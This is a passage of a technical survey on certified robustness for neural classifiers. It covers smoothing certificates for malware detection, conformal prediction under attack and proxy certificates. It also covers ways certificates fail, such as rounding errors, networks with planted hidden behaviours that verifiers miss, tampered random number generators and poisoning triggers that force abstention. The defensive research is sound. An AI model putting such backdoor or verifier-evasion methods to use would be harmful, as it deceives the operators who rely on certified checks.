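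Pfrommer and colleagues suggest plotting certified accuracy on the sensitive class against both the radius and the threshold, much as a ROC curve plots detection against false alarms. To compare methods at a single threshold, they use the one that gives both classes the same clean accuracy. This treats the methods equally but shows little about their use in malware detection, where operators typically want false positive rates below 0.1% to 1%. Fixing that rate first, as the RS-Del experiment does, is closer to how people use a detector.

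The radius must also match the noise that the system adds. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) summarise each program in 2,381 numbers. To make a noisy copy, they set a fifth of the groups of numbers to zero and add Gaussian noise to a tenth of the numbers in the other groups. They then calculate the radius by putting the majority's vote share into the ordinary Gaussian formula. In their worked example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious, which gives a radius of 0.23. This radius is a distance between summaries, so it does not show how many bytes an attacker could edit without changing the decision.

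The formula also assumes that noise is added to every number, and if some numbers get no noise, the certificate can be false. Suppose a detector flags a file when one of the numbers is positive, and for some file that number is 0.001. About 76% of the copies are flagged, which gives a radius of about 0.21 at their noise level of 0.3. But changing the number to −0.001, which is well within that radius, leaves 4% of the copies flagged and reverses the decision.

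### Certified edits and published attacks

Huang, Marchant and colleagues measured how much five published evasion methods change a file. Two have median changes of 17 and 58 bytes, within the 137-byte radius. Two others change tens of thousands of bytes, and the fifth changes about two million. Even the 582-byte radius is only about a thirtieth of the smallest of these three larger changes.

Deleting more bytes cannot close this gap. To certify 17,200 edits at t = 0.5, the system could keep only about ten bytes of a 250,000-byte program. At t = 5% it could keep about 44 bytes, which is still very little to judge a program by.

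Counting edits in whole machine instructions lets the certificate cover somewhat larger changes, because one instruction can span several bytes. At a 99.5% deletion rate, the median radius was 137 instructions or other units, with 96.8% clean accuracy. Many of the edits the certificate covers would break the program and be useless to an attacker, so the detector may withstand larger attacks than the certificate guarantees.

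Tests of the attacks give mixed support for this. The tests were run with 97% deletion, which certifies edits of at most 22 bytes at t = 0.5. The two attacks that make small edits succeeded on fewer than 1% of files even against the ordinary detector, so the certificate mainly covers attacks that already failed. Smoothing reduced the success of one attack that makes larger edits by 17 to 20 percentage points when the attacker had full access to the detector. For each of the two attacks that make the largest edits, success fell on one dataset and rose on the other, in one case from 76% to 100%.

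## Thresholds and certificates calibrated on data

Huang and colleagues tuned their malware detector to flag 0.5% of benign test files, but they had no guarantee of the same rate on new files. Conformal prediction computes a threshold from a sample of past inputs and guarantees a limit on the error rate for new ones. This guarantee no longer holds if an attacker alters the new inputs, but certified bounds on the scores can restore it.

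### A threshold from nine images

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that is likely to include the true one. The operator collects n labelled inputs that the network did not see in training, called the calibration set, and chooses an acceptable miss rate α. A miss is a set that leaves out the true label. The threshold takes three steps:

1. For each calibration input, record the network's score for the true label.
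2. Multiply α by n + 1 and round down to a whole number k.
3. Use the k-th smallest recorded score as the threshold t.

For a new input, the system returns every label that scores at least t.

Suppose nine calibration images have true-label scores of 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.96, and α is 20%. Then k is 2 and the threshold is 0.42. A new image that scores 0.60 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.15 for "fox" gets a set containing only "cat".

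The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. The new image's true-label score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The system misses the true label only if this score has one of the two lowest ranks, which happens 20% of the time. The argument holds for any network, however inaccurate, because a poor network produces a low threshold and large sets.

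Unlike a robustness certificate, this guarantee concerns whether the answer is right. But it is an average over all inputs, and an operator may care about only some of them. Suppose 50 of 100 images get a single label, which is wrong for ten of them, and the other 50 get a set containing every class. The sets contain the true label for 90% of the images, but an operator who acts automatically on single labels is right only 80% of the time.

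### Attacks on the scores and on the threshold

An altered image is no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. An attacker who can lower the true label's score by up to 0.25 can remove that label from the set for any image that originally scored below 0.67. Four of the nine calibration images score below 0.67, so the miss rate could rise from 20% to roughly 40%.

An attacker who can tamper with the calibration data can also move the threshold. Suppose the image that scores 0.31 for its true label scores 0.60 for another class. If the attacker changes its recorded label to that class, 0.60 replaces 0.31 in the list, and the threshold rises from 0.42 to 0.55. Because 0.55 was the third-smallest score in the original list, the expected miss rate rises to 30%.

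Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, tested this attack on CIFAR-10 with calibration sets of 100 to 150 images. Changing two labels reduced coverage, the share of prediction sets that include the true label, from 89.7% to 85.9%. Their defence assumes that up to a fixed number of labels are wrong and uses the lowest threshold that could result from correcting them. Allowing for two wrong labels kept coverage under attack at 90.1% but increased the average set size on unaltered data from 1.41 labels to 1.62.

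### Calibrating on worst-case scores

To protect against altered inputs, the operator replaces scores with their certified worst cases, in one of two places.

- **When a new input arrives.** The system computes an upper bound on each label's score over the perturbation set around the received input, and keeps every label whose bound reaches t. The original input lies in this set, so any label that would have passed originally still passes.
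- **During calibration.** The operator replaces each calibration score with its certified lower bound and computes a lower threshold from these. New inputs then need no certificate.

If an attack can move every score by at most 0.25, both versions have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.42 to 0.17. The set for the example image grows from "cat" to "cat" and "dog". The guaranteed coverage is still 80% and now holds under attack as well, but the larger set is less useful.

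In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) use the bounds from randomized smoothing. They average each score over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and apply Φ⁻¹ to the average. For every image, an attack of ℓ2 size r can move this transformed score by at most r/σ, so they lower the threshold on the transformed score by r/σ. With r = 0.5σ, a threshold of 0.42 on the mean score becomes 0.24.

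Their guarantee ignored the error from estimating the mean with a finite number of noisy copies. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) corrected this, but the allowance for that error often makes the sets include every class. Zargarbashi and colleagues made the sets smaller by using the distribution of the noisy scores, as Kumar and colleagues did for confidence certificates, and by bounding the calibration scores instead of the scores of new inputs. Robust sets can still be large. In a CIFAR-10 test that allowed for changes in every calibration image and for sampling error, the sets averaged 3.17 of the ten labels at radius 0.12 and 7.32 at radius 0.25. On unaltered images, they covered the true label 97.7% and 99.6% of the time, respectively.

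In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues instead took the bounds from network verifiers, which also allows ℓ∞ perturbations. They aimed for 90% coverage and attacked the test images with PGD, using ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100. The table gives coverage and average prediction set size under attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, coverage | Labels per set | CIFAR-100, coverage | Labels per set |
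|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8% | 1.72 | 89.0% | 6.70 |
| Smoothing, corrected | 100% | 10.00 | 100% | 100.00 |
| Smoothing, corrected and rescaled | 98.3% | 8.36 | 92.5% | 26.38 |
| Verifier, on each new image | 98.6% | 4.45 | 97.1% | 22.53 |
| Verifier, during calibration | 99.5% | 5.02 | 98.3% | 23.68 |

The attacks reduce the ordinary sets' coverage by only one or two points, since an ℓ2 change of 0.03 is small, equal to about eight brightness levels in a single colour value. The verified sets restore the guarantee, but their coverage exceeds the guaranteed level by 7 to 10 points and they are about three times as large. PGD may have missed the worst attacks, and the verifier's bounds are probably loose because the networks had no robust training. The comparison also puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because it had only 1,024 noisy copies per image. With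 so few copies, Yan and colleagues' correction alone adds almost 0.06 to the threshold.

The same approach works for networks that predict a quantity. Jeary and colleagues trained networks to predict an interval for the total reward in a simulated game. In one game, ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.04 reduced the coverage of ordinary intervals to 74.5%. Calibrating on worst-case scores raised coverage to 96.6% but made the intervals about 1.6 times as long.

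Later methods need fewer samples. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) bases the robust sets on a single yes-or-no certificate. *One Sample Is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) certifies the conformal procedure itself, so the system needs only one noisy copy of each input.

### A cheap test in place of a certificate

The one-sample idea also applies to robustness certificates. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the sampling behind a smoothing certificate with a proxy, a test of whether to trust a prediction that takes little computation. The proxy compares the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input with a threshold λ. They set λ so that wrong approvals, in which the proxy approves a prediction that an attack has flipped, stay below 5% of all inputs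 on average.

They choose λ with conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction by Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022). It can limit the average of any loss that never increases as the threshold rises. If each loss L is at most 1, the rule is to take the lowest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen rate

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the new input as if it had the largest possible loss.

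Calibration uses 200 to 500 images, which need no labels:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each image and record whether it succeeds at radius r.
2. Add noise to each image once and record the network's confidence in the predicted label.
3. Count a loss of 1 for every image that has no certificate but whose confidence exceeds λ.
4. Choose the lowest λ that keeps the average loss below a corrected rate.

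The system labels each new image by majority vote over 50 noisy copies. It then runs the network on one more noisy copy and approves the label if the network's confidence exceeds λ.

The proof has two parts. First, an attack within the radius can flip a prediction only if the original image has no certificate, so counting every uncertified approval as an error cannot understate the risk. Second, the attack can raise the confidence, but the noise limits how much more likely approval becomes. The Gaussian bound is concave, so it also applies to the average over images. To keep the risk below 5% under attacks of size 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the rate on unaltered images must stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or about 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, λ must be high enough that the proxy approves no more than 12 uncertified ones.

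The proof assumes the label is fixed, but an attack that leaves the smoothing certificate intact can still bring the vote close to a tie. A vote over only 50 copies may then return another class, and calibration doesn't count these errors.

### The ImageNet results

The results below are for the ImageNet classifier from the first section, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. In the fallback version, the system computes the full smoothing certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. A pass is one run of the network.

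| Method | Approved | Approved and correct | Measured error | Passes to certify | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | 56.08% | – | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 48.53% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | 72.35% | – | 2.29% | 779 | 829 |

The proxy therefore cuts the number of passes needed for certification by a factor of 1,950, but the number for the whole decision by a factor of only about 39, because finding the label still takes 50 passes. The best verified network in the comparison, LipNeXt, was correct and certified on 41.2% of images with a single pass. This is less than the proxy's 48.53%, but LipNeXt's guarantee holds for each image.

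The fallback version approves more images than smoothing because it includes the proxy's mistakes. The difference between 72.35% and 70.06% is exactly 2.29 points, so the measured error appears to be the share of unaltered images that the proxy approves but smoothing does not certify. Some of these images may be robust anyway. But an attack could raise the approval rate for such images, and the Gaussian bound limits it to about 4.3%.

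The average number of passes reported for the fallback also looks too low. The figure of 779 is based on the proxy refusing 39.9% of images, but an approval rate of 56.11% means that it refuses 43.9%. At that rate, the figure would be about 907, which is still less than half the number of passes smoothing requires.

The proxy does worse at larger radii. At radius 0.5, it approves 29.0% of images, while smoothing approves 54.7%, and at 0.75 it approves none. The corrected rate at 0.75 is about 0.08%, and because of the extra 1 in the formula, even a perfect record on fewer than about 1,200 calibration images could not meet it. A variant samples each calibration image 20,000 times to bound its worst case directly, so the rate needs no correction. On a stronger network with a denoiser, this variant approved 38.9% of images at radius 0.75.

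Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images directly. The proxy's false-approval rate under attack was 0.69% at radius 0.12 and 0.26% at 0.25, well below 5%, although a better attack might find more errors.

### What a 5% average permits

A guarantee is pointwise if it holds for each individual input, and marginal if it holds only on average over inputs. Smoothing's certificates are pointwise, apart from a small chance of sampling error, and the proxy's are marginal. Of 10,000 attacked inputs, the proxy's guarantee allows up to 500 wrong approvals on average. If one class makes up 5% of these inputs, the proxy could wrongly approve every member of it without exceeding that limit.

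Measured errors are less extreme but still uneven. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the corrected rate for unaltered images was 2.97%, but four of the ten classes exceeded it, with trucks highest at 3.46%. Errors were also more common just above the threshold. About 10% to 11% of images with a confidence between 0.66 and 0.88 were false approvals, compared with 0.1% of the tenth of images with the highest confidence. The average rate therefore understates the risk for an image that only just passes.

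The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, while an operator usually wants to know what share of approvals are wrong. For cats and deer, about 12% of approvals were for images without a certificate. That share can be much higher when the proxy approves few inputs. In a test on news articles, where the attacker could insert up to five tokens (words or parts of words), the proxy approved 4.5% of all articles, and 3.3% of all articles were approved without a certificate. The error rate was within the 5% limit, but nearly three-quarters of the approvals had no certificate.

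The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well. An operator usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold, so an unlucky sample affects every later decision. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured this variation by drawing 500 random calibration sets of each size on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.12, sets of 100 images gave an average error of 2.91% with a standard deviation of 1.68 points. A set one standard deviation worse than average has an error of about 4.6% on unaltered images, which raises the Gaussian bound on error under attack from 5% to 7.4%. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.34 points.

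Smoothing's α, by contrast, limits the sampling error for each input separately.

| | Smoothing, α = 0.1% | Proxy, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The limit applies to | each input | the average over inputs and calibration sets |
| Expected wrong approvals in 10,000 | at most 10 | at most 500 |
| Needs a representative calibration set | no | yes |
| Holds if the attacker chooses which inputs to send | yes | no |

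The last row matters most for security. The proxy's guarantee covers an attacker who alters each input, but it assumes that the original inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An attacker who can choose the originals could look for images that have no certificate but get high confidence under noise, and send only those. The proxy might then be wrong almost every time. The fallback version has the same weakness, because it runs the full certificate only on inputs that the proxy refuses.

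Calibrating a separate threshold for each class would limit the error within each class but require a larger calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring a model's robustness and deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

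## Certificates that fail or mislead in use

Unlike a conformal guarantee, a certificate for an individual input doesn't depend on calibration data, but it has other premises, and experiments have broken several of them. In some cases the computer ran a different function from the one the proof described, so the certificate was false. In others the certificate was true, but an operator might misunderstand what it guaranteed.

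### A margin lost to rounding

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, a network's score is 100 + x − 100, and the decision threshold is 0.2. For any x between 0.3 and 0.4, the exact score is at least 0.1 above the threshold, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic certifies "above". But the computer, working from left to right, rounds 100 + x to 100, subtracts 100 and gets a score of 0, so the system decides "below".

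The result of a computer's arithmetic can depend on the order of the operations as well as the number of digits it keeps. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in single precision, which has about seven significant digits, and as 1 in double precision. Subtracting 2²⁴ from 2²⁴ first would give the right answer, 1, in both formats.

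Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually tiny, and an error can reverse a decision only if it is larger than the distance between the score and the threshold. The certificates most at risk are therefore those where the lowest score in the perturbation set is barely above the threshold, even if the original input's score is well above it.

### False claims about verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases in two small image classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They took 32 certified images from each dataset and darkened each one until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just certify it. They then searched the perturbation set for an image that the running program misclassified. They did this for five ways of computing each network in PyTorch, for a total of 320 searches.

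The search succeeded in 82 cases, each of which disproved a certificate for the version of the program being tested. Of these, 32 involved a version that uses a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors. The search always succeeded when the program's margin at the verifier's worst-case image was below 0.00000083. The largest margin at which it succeeded was 0.00032.

Loose bounds can give accidental protection, but they don't guarantee it. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify such narrow margins. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, CROWN certified it, and they still found misclassified inputs in all five versions. They also warn against verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming that 0.09999 is safe, since nobody has proved that the numerical error is smaller than the difference.

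Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, point out that the darkened images are artificial, and that the misclassified ones lie outside the certified ball of the original photograph. They attacked unaltered MNIST test images instead. For each image they found a change that flipped the label, measured its ℓ2 size, and used a verifier to check whether the label was safe at that distance. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%) for an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a network with only one hidden neuron.

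These figures are partly due to rounding error in the measured size of the change. For linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues also ran a stricter test that allowed for this error, and the highest attack success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. In one attack that succeeded under the looser test, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the change measured 333.6087764918924. The certificate is false as stated, but an error of that size barely reduces the protection an operator gets from it.

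### Rounding outwards

Interval arithmetic can account for rounding if the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the three-digit example, 100 + x lies between 100.3 and 100.4, which rounds outward to [100, 101], and subtracting 100 gives [0, 1]. This interval contains the exact score and the computer's answer of 0. It also contains values on both sides of the threshold, so the verifier issues no certificate. When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of random linear classifiers this way, their attack no longer succeeded on any of the classifiers.

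But a verifier that subtracts 100 from 100 first gets [0.3, 0.4] and certifies "above". Those bounds hold in exact arithmetic but not for a program that adds in the other order. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program. They prove that outward rounding gives practical soundness if the program always uses the same order of operations and the verifier matches that order and the program's precision. If the order can vary, as it often does on parallel hardware, the verifier has to cover the worst order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

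To show what can go wrong, researchers planted hidden behaviours in an MNIST classifier, and these behaviours depended on how the computer added numbers. One modified network, running on a graphics card, classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed them ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

They then tested ten verifier configurations on four such networks. All ten detected the easiest hidden behaviour, and four detected a harder one. None detected the hardest one or the one triggered by a change of precision. The hardest never became active in the eight settings they tried, so for that network the failure is only a possibility.

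Szász and colleagues note that their attack, unlike Jia and Rinard's, does not need the verifier and the program to use different precision. But the attacker has to design the network, so the result matters most to an operator who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because a verifier has approved it. A large margin does not protect that operator, because the designer can make a small rounding difference change the whole network's behaviour.

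All the remedies for numerical error have drawbacks. Jia and Rinard expect exact arithmetic to be too slow, and the deployed network would have to use it too. Outward rounding is more practical, but a certificate for one implementation may not hold after the operator switches to a faster algorithm or lower precision. A third option is to restrict weights and neuron values to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes any numerical error, but researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks.

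### Traces in the noise

Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce this and suggest that sampling error may explain it. The attack counts as a success whenever a simple majority of noisy copies indicates a changed label, and it tries many altered images, so some will appear to succeed by luck. Jin and colleagues' figures support this explanation. The success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 noisy copies per image to 4.79% with 10,000, and extra copies reduce sampling error but not rounding errors.

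Voráček and Hein found that when a computer adds noise to a number and rounds the sum, the last digits can reveal the original number. They built a base classifier that uses those digits. For a single pixel value, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the smoothed classifier gives the opposite answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

The smoothing proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap so much that no base classifier can treat them very differently. In floating-point arithmetic, they may hardly overlap. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein can choose a second image, differing by at most 2/255 per value, so that a noisy copy of the first has about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second.

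Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy was 100% on 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test images could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to obtain false certificates for those images. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel cars whose makers programmed them to recognise an emissions test.

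Their remedy, sound sampling, removes the traces by restricting each noisy pixel to whole brightness levels. The computer draws the rounded value directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding the noise and then rounding. In the single-pixel example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which no longer reaches the counterexample.

| Time per image | Ordinary smoothing | Sound, noise reused | Sound, new noise |
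|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

If the same noise is reused for every image, the method adds almost no computation. The limit on each certificate's error probability still holds, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise samples could produce many false certificates at once.

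Ordinary and sound smoothing gave almost the same results on existing networks that nobody had designed to produce false certificates. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, ordinary smoothing certified 60.2% at a radius of 0.5 and sound smoothing certified 60.0%. Voráček and Hein still recommend the sound version, because having no known counterexample does not prove that the ordinary certificates are correct.

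### Tampered random numbers

Sound sampling assumes that the computer's random bits are fair. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tested ordinary smoothing when an attacker controls the random number generator. They altered a generator so that the noise was no longer Gaussian, for instance by making more of its values positive than negative. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, using 10,000 noisy copies of each, and compared the certified radii with those from the untampered generator.

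Among images that kept their label, the strongest version of this attack raised the radius by at least half for 28%, and a milder version did so for 9%. The largest increase from the strongest version was a factor of 81, for an image whose radius was already close to zero. No radius can exceed about 0.80 with these settings, so that image must have started below 0.01, with a vote share almost at the threshold.

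A larger radius may still be correct, because the original one may have understated the true safe distance. Dahiya and colleagues argue that many of the enlarged radii are unsafe, citing an ImageNet result from Cohen and colleagues. In that result, attacks on a smoothed classifier succeeded 17% of the time with changes of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53% of the time with changes of up to twice the radius.

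The tampering is hard to notice in normal use, because the altered generators barely affected the classifier's accuracy. The US standards institute NIST publishes 15 tests for random number generators. The tests missed the two subtlest attacks on short sequences, but three of them detected every altered generator on sequences of a million bits.

A million bits is only 15,625 random numbers of 64 bits, while certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies takes about 31 million random numbers. An operator therefore has more than enough data for a reliable test. However, the full set of tests takes hours to compute, so it can't be run continuously. Dahiya and colleagues recommend using longer test sequences, testing the Gaussian noise itself, and treating the generator as part of the system that needs protection.

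The attack requires control of the random number generator, which is a strong assumption, but there is a precedent. The US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a hidden weakness, and that generator became part of an official standard and the default in a widely used cryptography library.

### Wrong labels with large certified radii

A certificate covers only its perturbation set, even if the arithmetic and the noise are sound. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large but natural-looking changes to images. The altered images lay far outside the certified balls of the originals, and the classifiers gave them wrong labels with large certified radii. These certificates were valid, since small changes to the altered images would not have changed the wrong labels. The defenses failed because they assumed an attacker would make only changes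 that are small in ℓp distance.

Brightening every pixel value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by ten levels out of 255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 15, far outside a certified ball of radius 1.

An attacker can alter an image so that its score falls far on the wrong side of the threshold, and the altered image then has a large certified radius. An operator who treats a large radius as a sign that an image is genuine will trust this image more than many unaltered ones.

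An error caused by a brightness change does not disprove a certificate that never covered such changes. But an operator who expects them still needs a certificate whose perturbation set includes them.

### Radii as a guide for attackers

Cullen and colleagues warn in a position paper that attackers can avoid searching within the certified radius. They had already tested such an attack on smoothed classifiers in *Et Tu Certifications* (2024). According to Dahiya and colleagues, it succeeded more often than the best previous attacks and found smaller changes that flipped the label.

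These changes all lie outside the certified radius, so none of them contradicts a certificate. But they show that publishing the radius can do harm. By Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet figures, an attacker who knows that the radius is 0.5 has about an even chance of finding a successful change smaller than 1.0. A larger margin forces the attacker to make a larger change, but it also lets them skip a larger region when searching for one.

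Keeping the radius secret helps only against attackers who lack a copy of the base classifier and cannot submit enough noisy images to estimate the vote share. Anyone with a copy can run the same sampling procedure and compute the radius.

### Forcing the system to abstain

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, first released in 2021) demonstrates an attack that aims only to make the system abstain. The attacker tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger in an input makes certification fail. The missing certificate causes the damage, so the attacker does not need the network to predict a wrong label.

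The mistake here was to assume that abstaining does little harm. Suppose a system handles 10,000 images a day and normally sends 500 of them to human reviewers. If an attacker can make another 2,000 fail certification, the reviewers have five times as many images to check, although every certificate the system issues is still correct. Dahiya and colleagues note that tampering with the random numbers can have a similar effect. If the resulting noise shrinks the certified radii, the operator must use more computation on each image or leave more images undecided.

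A large margin does not protect the system if a trigger removes that margin, or if the attacker can submit new images already close to the threshold. Lowering the required radius would reduce abstentions but weaken the guarantee. The operator therefore has to plan a backup that can handle as many abstentions as an attacker can cause, which may be far more than a test set shows.
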